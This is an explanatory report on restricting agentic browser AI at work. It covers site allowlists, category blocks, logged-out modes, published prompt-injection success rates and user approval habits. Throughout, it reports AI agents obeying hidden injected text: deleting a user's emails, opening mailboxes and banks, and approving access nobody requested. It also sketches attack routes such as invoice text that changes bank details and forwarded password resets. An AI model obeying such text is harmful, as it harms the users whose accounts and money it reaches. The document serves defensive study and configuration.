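An Edge entry for a host also covers its subdomains, as with the archive address. If the invoicing host has a subdomain the team doesn't need, the administrator has to block it separately.

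If an accounting package puts invoicing and payroll on the same host, Edge can't allow the invoicing pages and block the payroll pages, because it ignores paths. The organization can instead restrict access in the accounting software by giving team members who use the agent an account with no payroll rights. This is worth doing even if the hosts are separate, because the restriction still holds if someone makes a mistake in the list.

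### From an inventory to a wider list

An organization first needs to find out which agents its employees already have. Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025) suggests that it sort its data into groups, from public information to data that must never reach another company's servers. The organization then classifies its AI tools, for example by whether the vendor uses customer content to improve its models. Finally, it decides which tools may handle which data and publishes a list of approved tools.

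Google wrote that guide for generative AI in general. For agents, the inventory also has to list every browser, extension and desktop app that can click and type, and the accounts each one can reach. A chatbot approved for public data may have gained a browser extension since it was last checked.

The administrator writes the allowlist from tasks rather than from a catalog of company websites. A specific task such as "Match this week's invoices to the supplier's orders" requires two hosts, while a vague one such as "Help the accounts team" produces a list of dozens, and nobody can tell which of them the agent needs.

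For the pilot, Anthropic tells owners to enable the extension for the organization, set a restrictive allowlist, limit who can install the extension, share its safety guide, and expand access after collecting feedback. It's safer to limit installation before enabling the extension, because otherwise anyone on the plan could install it from the Chrome Web Store in the meantime. Anthropic doesn't automatically notify employees when an Enterprise organization enables the extension, so the pilot group also needs a message explaining what the extension is for and which sites it can use.

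In Edge, the administrator assigns the configuration to a Microsoft Entra group, a set of users in the company's directory. Changes can take up to 90 minutes to reach a computer. On a test machine, the administrator can open edge://policy, click "Reload Policies", confirm that all three policies appear, and restart the browser before trying the five addresses. If the option to browse doesn't appear in Copilot's menu, another policy, Microsoft365CopilotChatIconEnabled, may be off. Chrome's settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours, so a test just after a change can fail even if the settings are correct.

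An accounts team's pilot should run through at least one month-end, when the work is heaviest and the unusual tasks come up. During that time, the testers should write down every refusal, with the address, the task and the reason the agent gave for going there. The refusals fall into a few types:

- **A missing piece of an approved site.** The supplier's portal may send users to login.brightsupply.example to sign in. The administrator can add that exact host after checking that it belongs to the supplier.
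- **A site for a task nobody planned.** Someone asks the agent to track a delivery, and it tries a courier's website. The team has to decide whether it wants the agent to do this job at all.
- **A site that has nothing to do with the task.** If the agent tries to open webmail while it's matching invoices, the tester should stop the task and keep the invoice for the security team.

A pilot with no refusals may mean that the testers barely used the agent or that somebody allowed too many sites.

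The administrator should widen the list one host at a time and repeat the five tests after each change. If a task keeps needing more hosts, it probably isn't a good task for an agent with access to company accounts.

### What the lists leave open

Each list applies only to one vendor's agent. Northfield's Copilot list doesn't apply to Claude, and neither its Copilot list nor its Claude list applies to ChatGPT's extension or to Comet. If Copilot won't open the payroll site, an employee could try another vendor's extension, unless the company also controls which extensions and browsers people can install.

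An older Chrome setting may help with this. As Google described it in 2024, administrators can prevent all extensions from injecting scripts, reading cookies or altering web requests on up to 100 URLs. Adding the payroll site would restrict even extensions the administrator doesn't know about. The setting covers Chrome apps and extensions, so it presumably doesn't affect Gemini, which is part of the browser. The administrator would need to test whether it also stops an extension that works from screenshots.

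An agent covered by a list may still get a blocked site's data another way, such as through ChatGPT's Computer Use feature, a connected app or a payroll file attached to an email.

A blocked page may also still load for the employee. If someone types a blocked address into Cowork's built-in browser, the page opens under a banner that reads "This site is blocked by your organization's policy", and Claude's tools are disabled there. This is sensible because employees such as payroll staff may still need the page for their work. But a tester who sees the page open can wrongly conclude that the block has failed. The proper test is to ask Claude to read something on the page. The employee can still copy a salary table from the blocked page and paste it into the chat.

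In Edge, the lists control where Copilot can navigate and click, while a different setting controls whether it can read the page an employee has open. An employee could therefore open a payroll site that Copilot isn't allowed to browse and ask Copilot to summarize it. To prevent this, the company has to protect the page with a data loss prevention policy, which recognizes sensitive information and stops it from leaving the company. When such a policy covers a page, Copilot tells the employee that the organization doesn't allow it to access the content. Microsoft says these policies also apply while Copilot browses, including limits on copying and pasting sensitive data.

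Finally, the list can't stop content on one allowed site from causing harm on another. A supplier writes the text on its invoices, and the agent reads it while it has access to Northfield's invoicing site. A dishonest supplier could include an instruction to change the bank account for future payments, and the list wouldn't block the change because both sites are allowed. Copilot asks for the user's input before the final step of saving or submitting, which gives the user a chance to notice. The company should also keep its rule that a second person confirms any change to a supplier's bank details, preferably by phone.

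### Whether to ban agentic browsers at work

In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner advised in its report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future to minimize ..." TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* names the analysts as Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* describes the advice as lasting until companies can adequately manage the risks.

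Gartner argued that the default settings put user experience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine lists several of Gartner's scenarios, and a narrow allowlist protects against some better than others. A phishing site wouldn't be on the list, so the agent couldn't open it and give away a password. The agent also couldn't complete an employee's security training or order the wrong item from a shop if those sites weren't listed. But mistakes and prompt injection remain possible on every site the company allows, as in the supplier example.

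Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that Gartner's definition of an AI browser includes a sidebar for summarizing the content of a tab. The list also doesn't restrict this sidebar. In Edge, for example, a company can restrict where the agent clicks and still leave the sidebar able to read the page.

The Security Boulevard opinion piece *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Enforcement is a real problem, since banning Comet by name doesn't block an extension in ordinary Chrome or Copilot in Edge, which may already be on every laptop. But allowlists have the same problem. Someone who installs Comet despite a ban would also install it to get around Claude's allowlist, so the company has to control what people install under either policy.

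Unlike a ban, controlled use gives employees an approved way to do the work. An employee with a tool that handles invoices has less reason to look for another. Microsoft makes this argument for its own product, which it has a commercial interest in promoting. If employees still use common consumer AI apps, Edge can check what they type or upload, block sensitive data and direct them to Copilot. This requires a Microsoft 365 E5 subscription and incurs usage-based charges.

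The ban is much easier to get right because there are no patterns to test, no precedence rules to work out and no growing list to maintain. For a small company with nobody to look after a list, that probably outweighs the time an agent would save.

Gartner's advice was reasonable when it appeared, since Edge's agent for business was in private preview and Anthropic's extension was still in beta. A year later, it's too broad for companies that can manage their browsers and extensions. These companies can follow most of the advice by blocking every agent except one and limiting that one to a few sites for a tested task. A complete ban still makes sense for companies that can't control what employees install, for work that requires zero data retention if the available agent doesn't support it, and for teams that can't name a task worth the effort.

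## How much the controls reduce exposure

The choice between banning an agent and restricting it depends partly on how much safer the restrictions make it. The risk depends on how likely the agent is to follow hostile text it reads and what it can reach when it does. Training and classifiers make the agent less likely to follow such text, while site lists, category rules and logged-out modes mainly limit what it can reach.

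The average exposure per attack is roughly the attack success rate multiplied by the number of accounts each success exposes. If 1 in 100 attacks succeeds and each success exposes 20 accounts, an attack exposes 0.2 accounts on average. Cutting the success rate to 1 in 1,000 or the number of accounts to two lowers the average to 0.02. Reducing the number of accounts is more dependable, because even persuasive text can't expose an account that the agent has no way to open. The success rate is measured against particular attacks, and a better attack may raise it.

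Nearly all the published numbers concern the first quantity.

### What Anthropic measured in its 2025 pilot

When Anthropic announced its pilot of Claude in Chrome in August 2025, it reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Those attacks put text where a person is unlikely to see it but an agent may read it, such as an invisible form field, the web address or a tab title.

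Between the two measurements, Anthropic improved the standing instructions that Claude receives before the user's request and blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites. It had also begun to build and test classifiers for suspicious instructions. The company didn't report the effect of each defense separately, so the fall from 23.6% to 11.2% can't be credited to the category blocks or to any other single change.

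All the tests ran in autonomous mode, an experimental setting in which Claude worked without most of its requests for approval. The announcement calls permissions the "first line of defense", but the tests couldn't measure how much refusing requests helps because no user was there to refuse them. A user who read every prompt might have stopped some of the attacks that got through, though one who had permanently allowed their webmail might have stopped none of the attacks on it.

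One of the test attacks suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with blocking sites. An email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude initially deleted the user's emails, but with the new safeguards it identified the request as a likely phishing attempt and deleted nothing. The whole attack took place in the mailbox, so blocking bank or piracy sites would not have stopped it. Such blocks probably also had little effect on the four browser-specific attack types, which Anthropic defined by where the hostile text was hidden, not by where it sent the agent.

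Willison called the 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate". That seems fair for an agent with a mailbox open, since about one deliberate attack in nine would work.

### How the rate fell below 0.08%

Anthropic says on its current safety page that its safeguards reduce the success rate to less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8. The number almost certainly comes from a browser test that included Opus 4.8 for comparison, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.

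The test used 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, developed the attacks. The attacker made 10 attempts in each environment, or 1,290 in all, and a program in the environment checked whether each attempt had worked. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8, a rate of 0.078%.

Opus 4.8 ran inside Claude Cowork with "auto mode" on, which combines probes that check incoming material for hostile instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Auto mode appears to correspond to the "Automatically approve" setting in the side panel. Without these safeguards, the same model followed the hostile text in 31.5% of attempts. Cowork customers always have some protection because the probes are always on, but the 0.08% rate measured with auto mode on doesn't apply to "Skip all approvals"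 mode, which has no check on actions.

Anthropic's main browser results so far, taking the tests with extended reasoning where it reports both kinds, are these:

| Published | Model and test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot, 123 cases, autonomous mode | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8, 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
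| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, 129 environments, auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, 129 environments, auto mode | 3.7% | 0% |

Anthropic moved to a harder test between November and May, so the last column does not show one steady decline. The unprotected rate rose from 8.0% to 31.5% because of this change. Opus 4.8's rate on the old test was near zero. The red-teamers developed the new attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledges in its May system card that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

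The two rows for Opus 4.8 are more useful because the unprotected rate is the same in both, so the drop from 0.5% to 0.08% presumably comes from better safeguards around the model. Anthropic's November 2025 update allows a similar comparison. Against an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, the original launch safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic credits better classifiers and a better response once they detect an attack. It doesn't mention site lists in either test, so neither result shows what a site list adds.

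The zero for Opus 5 has attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also cites OpenAI's December 2025 statement that the problem may never be fully solved. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at about 0.23%. But the ten attempts in each environment had a lot in common, so it may be better to count environments. With zero out of 129, up to 2.3% of such environments could still be vulnerable at the same confidence level.

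The choice of model also matters. Anthropic describes browser use as one of the uses suited to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model. Anthropic (2026) reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5, compared with 1.0% against the larger Opus 5.5. When Haiku operated a computer through its screen, the figure was 24.4%. Anthropic ran these tests without its extra protections, so the results understate the safety of the finished product, but someone who picks the cheaper model for browsing may be relying more on those protections.

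Less evidence has been published about other products. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in June 2026, only Anthropic gave an attack success rate for browsing. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, which covered connected apps, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. The Gray Swan benchmark does compare developers. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5. But Anthropic reported those results itself, and the benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, not browser extensions.

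### Academic tests that restrict sites or data

No published evaluation appears to isolate the effect of any of the three controls. Doing so would require running the same agent against the same attacks with and without a site list, a category block or the user's logged-in sessions, and a few research projects come close to this.

*SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents, tracking where data came from and limiting where it may go. Its test suite has 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For attacks that inject instructions, the researchers assume the model has already been fooled. Once the hostile text reaches the model, their software replaces the model's choice with a fixed series of browser actions that serve the attacker, and the test measures what each defense lets through. This is the right way to study reach because the result doesn't depend on how well the model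 resists the attack in a given run.

The 56 ordinary tasks also give an idea of how much legitimate work restrictions would block. Of these, 34 stay within one origin and 22 cross between origins, so confining the agent to a single origin would make 39% of the tasks impossible as designed. In 15 tasks, the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next, so a user couldn't approve every detail in advance. The researchers chose this mix of tasks, so it may not reflect what people ask agents to do.

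The suite also includes attacks that contain no instructions. In these, the attacker changes data that the model uses to decide what to do, such as a delivery address on a page the task requires. Site lists offer almost no protection against these attacks if the page belongs to an allowed site.

*SPIDES* tested security by refusing every request that the attacker had influenced and approving the rest. Users won't sort requests that reliably, so a defense that depends on their approval would probably do worse in daily use.

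The study of the same-origin policy by Wang and colleagues uses pairs of web pages, one with fictional private information and the other with the injected text. The agent has a normal task on each page. An attacking model writes the injection, and an evaluating model scores the outcome from 1 to 10 and labels the attack a success or failure. The attack counts as a failure if the agent leaks the wrong information or notices the injection and refuses it. The attack requires the private data and the hostile page to be in the same agent's history. A site grant that leaves out either page would prevent that, and starting a new conversation between the two tasks should too.

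*Mind the Web* (2025) describes how hostile text can send an agent to a site the attacker controls while the agent still has access to the user's signed-in accounts. A strict allowlist would stop the agent from opening that site. One of the study's demonstrations uses an agent called Browser Use to target the hosts file, a system file on the user's computer. Logging out wouldn't help in that case because no website account is involved. Running the agent in a remote browser probably would, because the user's files aren't on that machine.

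Testing the controls directly wouldn't be hard. Researchers could run the same attacks against one agent while varying the site list and the logged-in sessions, and record which accounts the agent reached and how many ordinary tasks it completed. Vendors could do this most easily because they already have the test environments.

### Where each control would have stopped three attacks

For now, the best substitute is to work out at which step each control would have acted in attacks that researchers or vendors have disclosed.

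Brave's security team demonstrated a prompt injection attack against Perplexity's Comet in 2025. According to Vardanyan, the team hid instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the browser acted on other sites, such as by fetching one-time passwords from the user's email or opening banking portals. Brave makes a competing browser, but Vardanyan reports that other security vendors later confirmed the underlying problem.

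The second is the email-deletion attack from Anthropic's pilot. The third comes from Hossen, who studied pages that ask a user to approve access, such as a request to let an outside app use an account. Injected text got agents to approve access never mentioned in the user's task. Without a defense, the agents completed the harmful action, a single button press or form submission, in every attack run of the main evaluation. That success rate is far higher than 0.08%. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap shows how much the success rate depends on the attack, the model and the safeguards.

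| Attack | Site permissions | Block on financial sites | No existing logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet: a summary leads to email and banking | Stop it when the agent tries to open the mailbox or bank, if neither has a grant | Stops the bank but not the mailbox | The agent reads the text and may obey it, but finds only login pages |
| Claude: an email gets other emails deleted | Don't stop it, because the task requires the mailbox | Doesn't apply | Stops it, and stops the task too |
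| Consent page: the agent approves unrelated access | Stop it only if the approval page is on a host without a grant | Doesn't apply unless the account is financial | Stops it if approval requires a login |

In the Comet attack, a strict allowlist could also have kept the agent from reading the hostile page, but only if the list left out that page's site.

Site permissions would have been most useful against the attack on Comet, because summarizing one page doesn't require access to a mailbox. Blocking financial sites would have helped less than it seems, since one-time passwords arrive by email and can help an attacker get into other accounts.

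The consent attack's effects last longer than those of the other attacks. Clearing the agent's cookies logs it out, but an outside app that has received access generally keeps it until the account's owner removes it in the account's settings. In Hossen's proposed defense, the server that receives the approval compares the requested access with what the user's task authorized. A site list can't make that comparison because it contains only hosts, with no information about the purpose of a click.

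### Twenty accounts, four of them financial

Suppose a user's everyday browser is signed in to 20 accounts, each on a different website, and four of them are financial. The agent follows a prompt injection and tries to open as many of the accounts as it can. Assume also that each control works as intended and the user approves nothing extra.

| Control | Existing accounts within reach |
|---|---|
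| None | 20 |
| Complete block on financial sites | 16 |
| Strict allowlist of three sites | 3 |
| Logged-out mode | 0 |

Blocking financial sites reduces the number of exposed accounts by a fifth, from 20 to 16, though the blocked accounts may hold most of the money. This assumes the block list is complete, but real category lists miss some sites. Under an ask-first rule, such as Claude's current one for financial sites, 16 accounts are exposed if the user declines and up to 20 if the user always clicks "Allow".

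An allowlist of three sites limits exposure to the user's accounts on those three only if the agent can't use any other site. In ChatGPT's extension, the agent can ask to use sites that aren't on the list, so the number is three plus any the user approves. The number would be lower if some of the listed sites were public pages where the user has no account, such as a railway timetable.

The zero for logged-out mode counts only existing accounts, not what the agent can learn from the request, its memory or connected apps.

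If one of the three allowed sites is the user's main mailbox, an attacker who controls the agent can use password resets to get into accounts on many sites that aren't on the list. The attacker can request a reset from their own computer and have the agent forward the link. Replacing the mailbox with a less powerful account might reduce exposure more than shortening the list from three sites to two.

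By these numbers, site controls look weak compared with the safeguards around the model. The allowlist cuts the number of exposed accounts from 20 to three, which is less than a sevenfold reduction. In Anthropic's July test, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a reduction of about 400 times. If the two reductions simply multiplied, auto mode would lower a user's risk far more than the allowlist would.

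The 400-fold reduction applies only to the attacks in that test. A new technique that neither the probes nor the classifier detects could succeed at close to the unprotected rate, and the user would have no warning. The allowlist would still limit the attacker to three accounts, so it is most useful when the other safeguards fail.

### A thousand attempts at 0.08%

A success rate of 0.08% sounds negligible, and for one attempt it nearly is. Over many attempts it adds up. If each attempt has a 0.08% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.9992 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 45%. That leaves about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds:

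1 − (1 − 0.0008)^1,000 ≈ 0.55

For 100 attempts the figure is about 8%, and for 10,000 it is above 99.9%. An attempt here means hostile text that the agent reads, so one careful user may go a long time without encountering any. A company with thousands of employees could reach 1,000 attempts much sooner, and an attacker who places the same text on a popular page could reach that number in a day.

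Anthropic's results show why real attempts may not be independent. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 without safeguards followed hostile text in 31.5% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in about 98% of the environments. The actual figure was 62.8%, because successful attempts were concentrated in some environments while all ten failed in others.

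Clustering like this changes the chance of at least one success but not the average number of successes. At a 0.08% success rate, 1,000 attempts produce 0.8 successes on average, whether or not they are independent. But if those attempts consist of 100 different attacks, each repeated ten times, and each attack either always works or never does, the chance of any success falls to about 8%. An attack that does work then succeeds all ten times. A company could therefore go a long time without a compromise and then have several employees compromised in one morning.

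The attack success rate can also shift as attackers learn from failures and vendors change the model and its safeguards. The tests may overstate the danger in one respect, because Anthropic let its attackers work directly on the test scenarios and try repeatedly. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup, and each failure increases the risk of detection.

Safeguards may also help less against a persistent attacker than against a single attempt. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, safeguards lowered the attack success rate per attempt from 7.1% to 5.1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 50% of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and 57% with them, a difference that Anthropic considers statistically insignificant. The browser safeguards did far better, but a low success rate for one attempt does not guarantee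 a low rate after hundreds.

### A harmless test with a spare account

Readers can check whether their own settings keep the agent out of an account by asking it to open a page it shouldn't be able to reach. This test doesn't require hostile text, whereas a 0.08% attack success rate is too low for readers to measure themselves.

1. **Create the account.** Open a free account with an online notes service that permits agents, using a spare email address and a password used nowhere else. Save one note with a made-up phrase, such as "copper heron 41". Don't add a payment card or anything personal.
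2. **Check that the agent can get in.** Sign in to the service in the browser the agent uses, allow the site, and ask the agent to open the note and report the phrase. If it can't do this, a later failure proves nothing.
3. **Test the site rule.** Change the phrase, then block the site or remove its grant. Start a new chat and make the same request.
4. **Test a link.** With the rule still in place, change the phrase again. Put an ordinary link to the note on a page the agent may use, and ask the agent to follow it. Some setups might handle a link differently from an address that the user names.
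5. **Test the logged-out state.** Lift the block, clear the notes site's cookies in the agent's browser, and ask once more in a new chat.
6. **Try the other routes.** Restore the block, sign in again, and repeat the request through anything else the agent can use, such as a second browser or a feature that controls desktop apps.

Changing the phrase each time matters because the agent may remember the old one.

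| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the new phrase | The control doesn't cover that route |
| It reports an old phrase | The answer came from a chat or from memory, so the control is still untested |
| The browser or app shows a notice that the site is blocked | The block works on that route |
| The agent asks for permission | The site is ask-first, not blocked; decline and see whether the agent stops |
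| The agent says it can't, but no notice appears | Unclear, because the model may have refused on its own; check the browser's history |
| The agent reaches a login page | The session is gone, but the agent can still open the site |

The test works best for firm blocks and logged-out modes, which should both hold even when the user asks to bypass them. It is less informative about automatic approval, because software that decides whether a site suits the task may treat the user's direct request as a good reason to open a site it might have refused during an attack.

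Planting a prompt injection would be a poor alternative because it would mostly test the model's resistance to one piece of text. Even 20 failed injections in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The test could also break the vendor's rules.

It's a good idea to run step 3 in the same browser, with the same kind of rule, before trusting a block on a bank or a main mailbox. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after a major update, since vendors sometimes change how the agent reaches a site. After testing, it's best to delete the spare account and remove its entry from the site list.

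## How people set these controls in practice

The example of the user with 20 accounts assumed that people keep a control in place and approve nothing extra. Hardly anyone has published data on whether users of agentic browsers do that. Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents, a few surveys and experiments, and older research on phones and web browsers.

### Browser agents: installations but no settings

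No vendor appears to have published the share of its users who run a browser agent logged out, give sites permanent grants or turn on automatic approval. OpenAI offered logged-out mode in Atlas for more than nine months but doesn't seem to have released a figure for how many people chose it.

The available telemetry measures downloads and installations, not how people set these controls. TechIntelPro's *Cyberhaven Reports Rapid Corporate Adoption of ChatGPT Atlas* gives figures from Cyberhaven, which sells software for tracking sensitive business data. Soon after Atlas launched, at least one employee had downloaded it at 27.7% of the enterprises in Cyberhaven's data, and 1.7% of corporate Macs had it installed. These figures don't distinguish employees who always used logged-out mode from those who let the agent into every account.

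Lab studies of browser agents don't show how people set these controls either. *PrivWeb* (2025) observed how 14 people, with an average age of 23, managed their privacy while using web agents, far too few to estimate how common any setting is. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, on eight more. They watched recordings of the agent, so the study couldn't show which permissions they would have given it in their own browsers.

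Until recently, some products had no controls whose use could be measured. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controlled. OpenAI's cloud browser, which has site settings, only came out that July.

### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on an agent in daily use, though they describe Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

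These numbers don't prove that users click without reading, though people often cite them as proof. Most requests are for routine commands, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative because it shows that they are willing to say no. But someone may reject a plan because it's a clumsy way to do the job, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

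Users' saved settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. It's not quite clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

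A browser user who allows all of google.com just to avoid a prompt about the calendar is doing much the same thing as a programmer who lets an agent run every Python script just to avoid approving one.

More experienced users also tend to be more permissive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Growing trust may not explain the whole difference. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much may have been keener to automate from the start.

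The same experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says they don't intervene much more often. Across all users, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interruptions for these reasons are useful supervision, but they are weak evidence that anyone is watching for an attack.

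It's hard to say whether these figures would be higher or lower for browser agents. Loose settings are less risky for programmers because they can undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their files, whereas a sent email can't be taken back. But programmers also understand the requests better than most people understand what an agent might do with access to a website.

### What people say they allow, and what they approve

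Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People rarely overstate their carelessness, so the true share is probably higher.

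In the survey, 58.9% said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information, and 61.7% ruled out sensitive data. Yet drafting email replies is among the first uses that vendors advertise for browser agents. Either the practitioners surveyed are unusually cautious, or many people will drop this rule once an agent can clear their inbox.

An experiment suggests that the second explanation is at least plausible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

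One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance, with one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those with model review. Only the gap with the 60% group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The main reason for the low rate is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked.

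| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people who had set an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow", since the agent didn't ask them, so it may contain a larger share of people inclined to say yes. That can't explain the whole gap, because across all participants and rules, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the rules group, against 40% among people who decided each time. The experiment can't show why. My best guess, which nobody has tested, is that people felt the rules already protected them.

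Nearly half of the people who wrote rules (17 of 35) approved at least one action that they hadn't requested and had said before the task that the assistant should never take. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

The setting was artificial because participants had no money or messages of their own at stake, and no attacker prompted the agent's unrequested actions. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. Still, "ask" in this experiment works much like "Always ask" in ChatGPT's cloud browser. Both look cautious but delay the decision until the user is in the middle of something.

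People's preferences also vary too much for one default to suit everyone. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant in the year 2049 and to decide which data it could share with which app. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports that the same person might share their location with one app and refuse it to another, and that few requests got the same answer from everybody. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little, and that fewer were willing to have their permissions enforced automatically after the assistant had made mistakes. Because the scenario was imaginary, the answers show what people think they want but are weak evidence of what they would click.

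### What phones and web browsers went through first

Android phones raised similar problems earlier. Studies reviewed by Salerno and colleagues found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and had trouble understanding them. Phones originally asked for permissions when the user installed an app. The main platforms later switched to asking when an app tries to use something, such as the user's location, which gives people a better idea of what the request is for.

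Wu and colleagues argue that this redesign suits phones because an app needs only a few resources. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single task, so the same approach brings back the constant interruptions. An agent may also ask for access because of something it read on a hostile page, whereas a phone app asks because its developer programmed it to.

Research on browser security warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, which is probably also true of an agent's requests for approval. The research also found that a warning's design changes how people respond, but this is harder to apply to agents. Leaving is usually the right response to a warning about a dangerous site, whereas most of an agent's requests are legitimate, so a design that made people refuse more often could make the agent useless.

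### How a careful setting becomes a loose one

The best evidence on repeated prompts comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the hotel example, Claude's manual mode could produce 30 requests if the user allowed each action separately, so a second trip would take the user past 50.

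A strict setting is most annoying when it stops a task while the user is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the old default prevented people from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers responded by skipping the checks altogether. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, told Anthropic that fatigue was pushing its engineers toward doing the same. Someone who returns to a stalled browser task can likewise answer the one question or make sure it never comes up again.

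**Grants under time pressure.** Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they check less when they are short of time. One complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Granting a broad permission saves time immediately, while any harm comes weeks later in an unrelated task. This explanation fits the interviews and the "don't ask again" figures, but no one seems to have tested it by putting users under time pressure.

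ChatGPT's cloud browser starts with a strict setting, and Claude's Cowork side panel starts with a loose one. In the Claude Code data, the default was manual approval, but a quarter of sessions bypassed the checks, so people will clearly leave a strict default that gets in their way. Whether they will leave a loose one is unknown, but I expect far fewer to, because a missing prompt doesn't annoy them.

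Vendors can also change a default for existing users. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already picked a default, and people who had could get a one-time prompt suggesting the switch. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow a week later on those plans. Anthropic must now know how many people went back to manual approval, and that number would be more informative about defaults than anything published so far.

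### Should software do the approving?

Anthropic's case for automatic approval rests mainly on the same experiment. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. An owner might look harder than the testers, who were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful.

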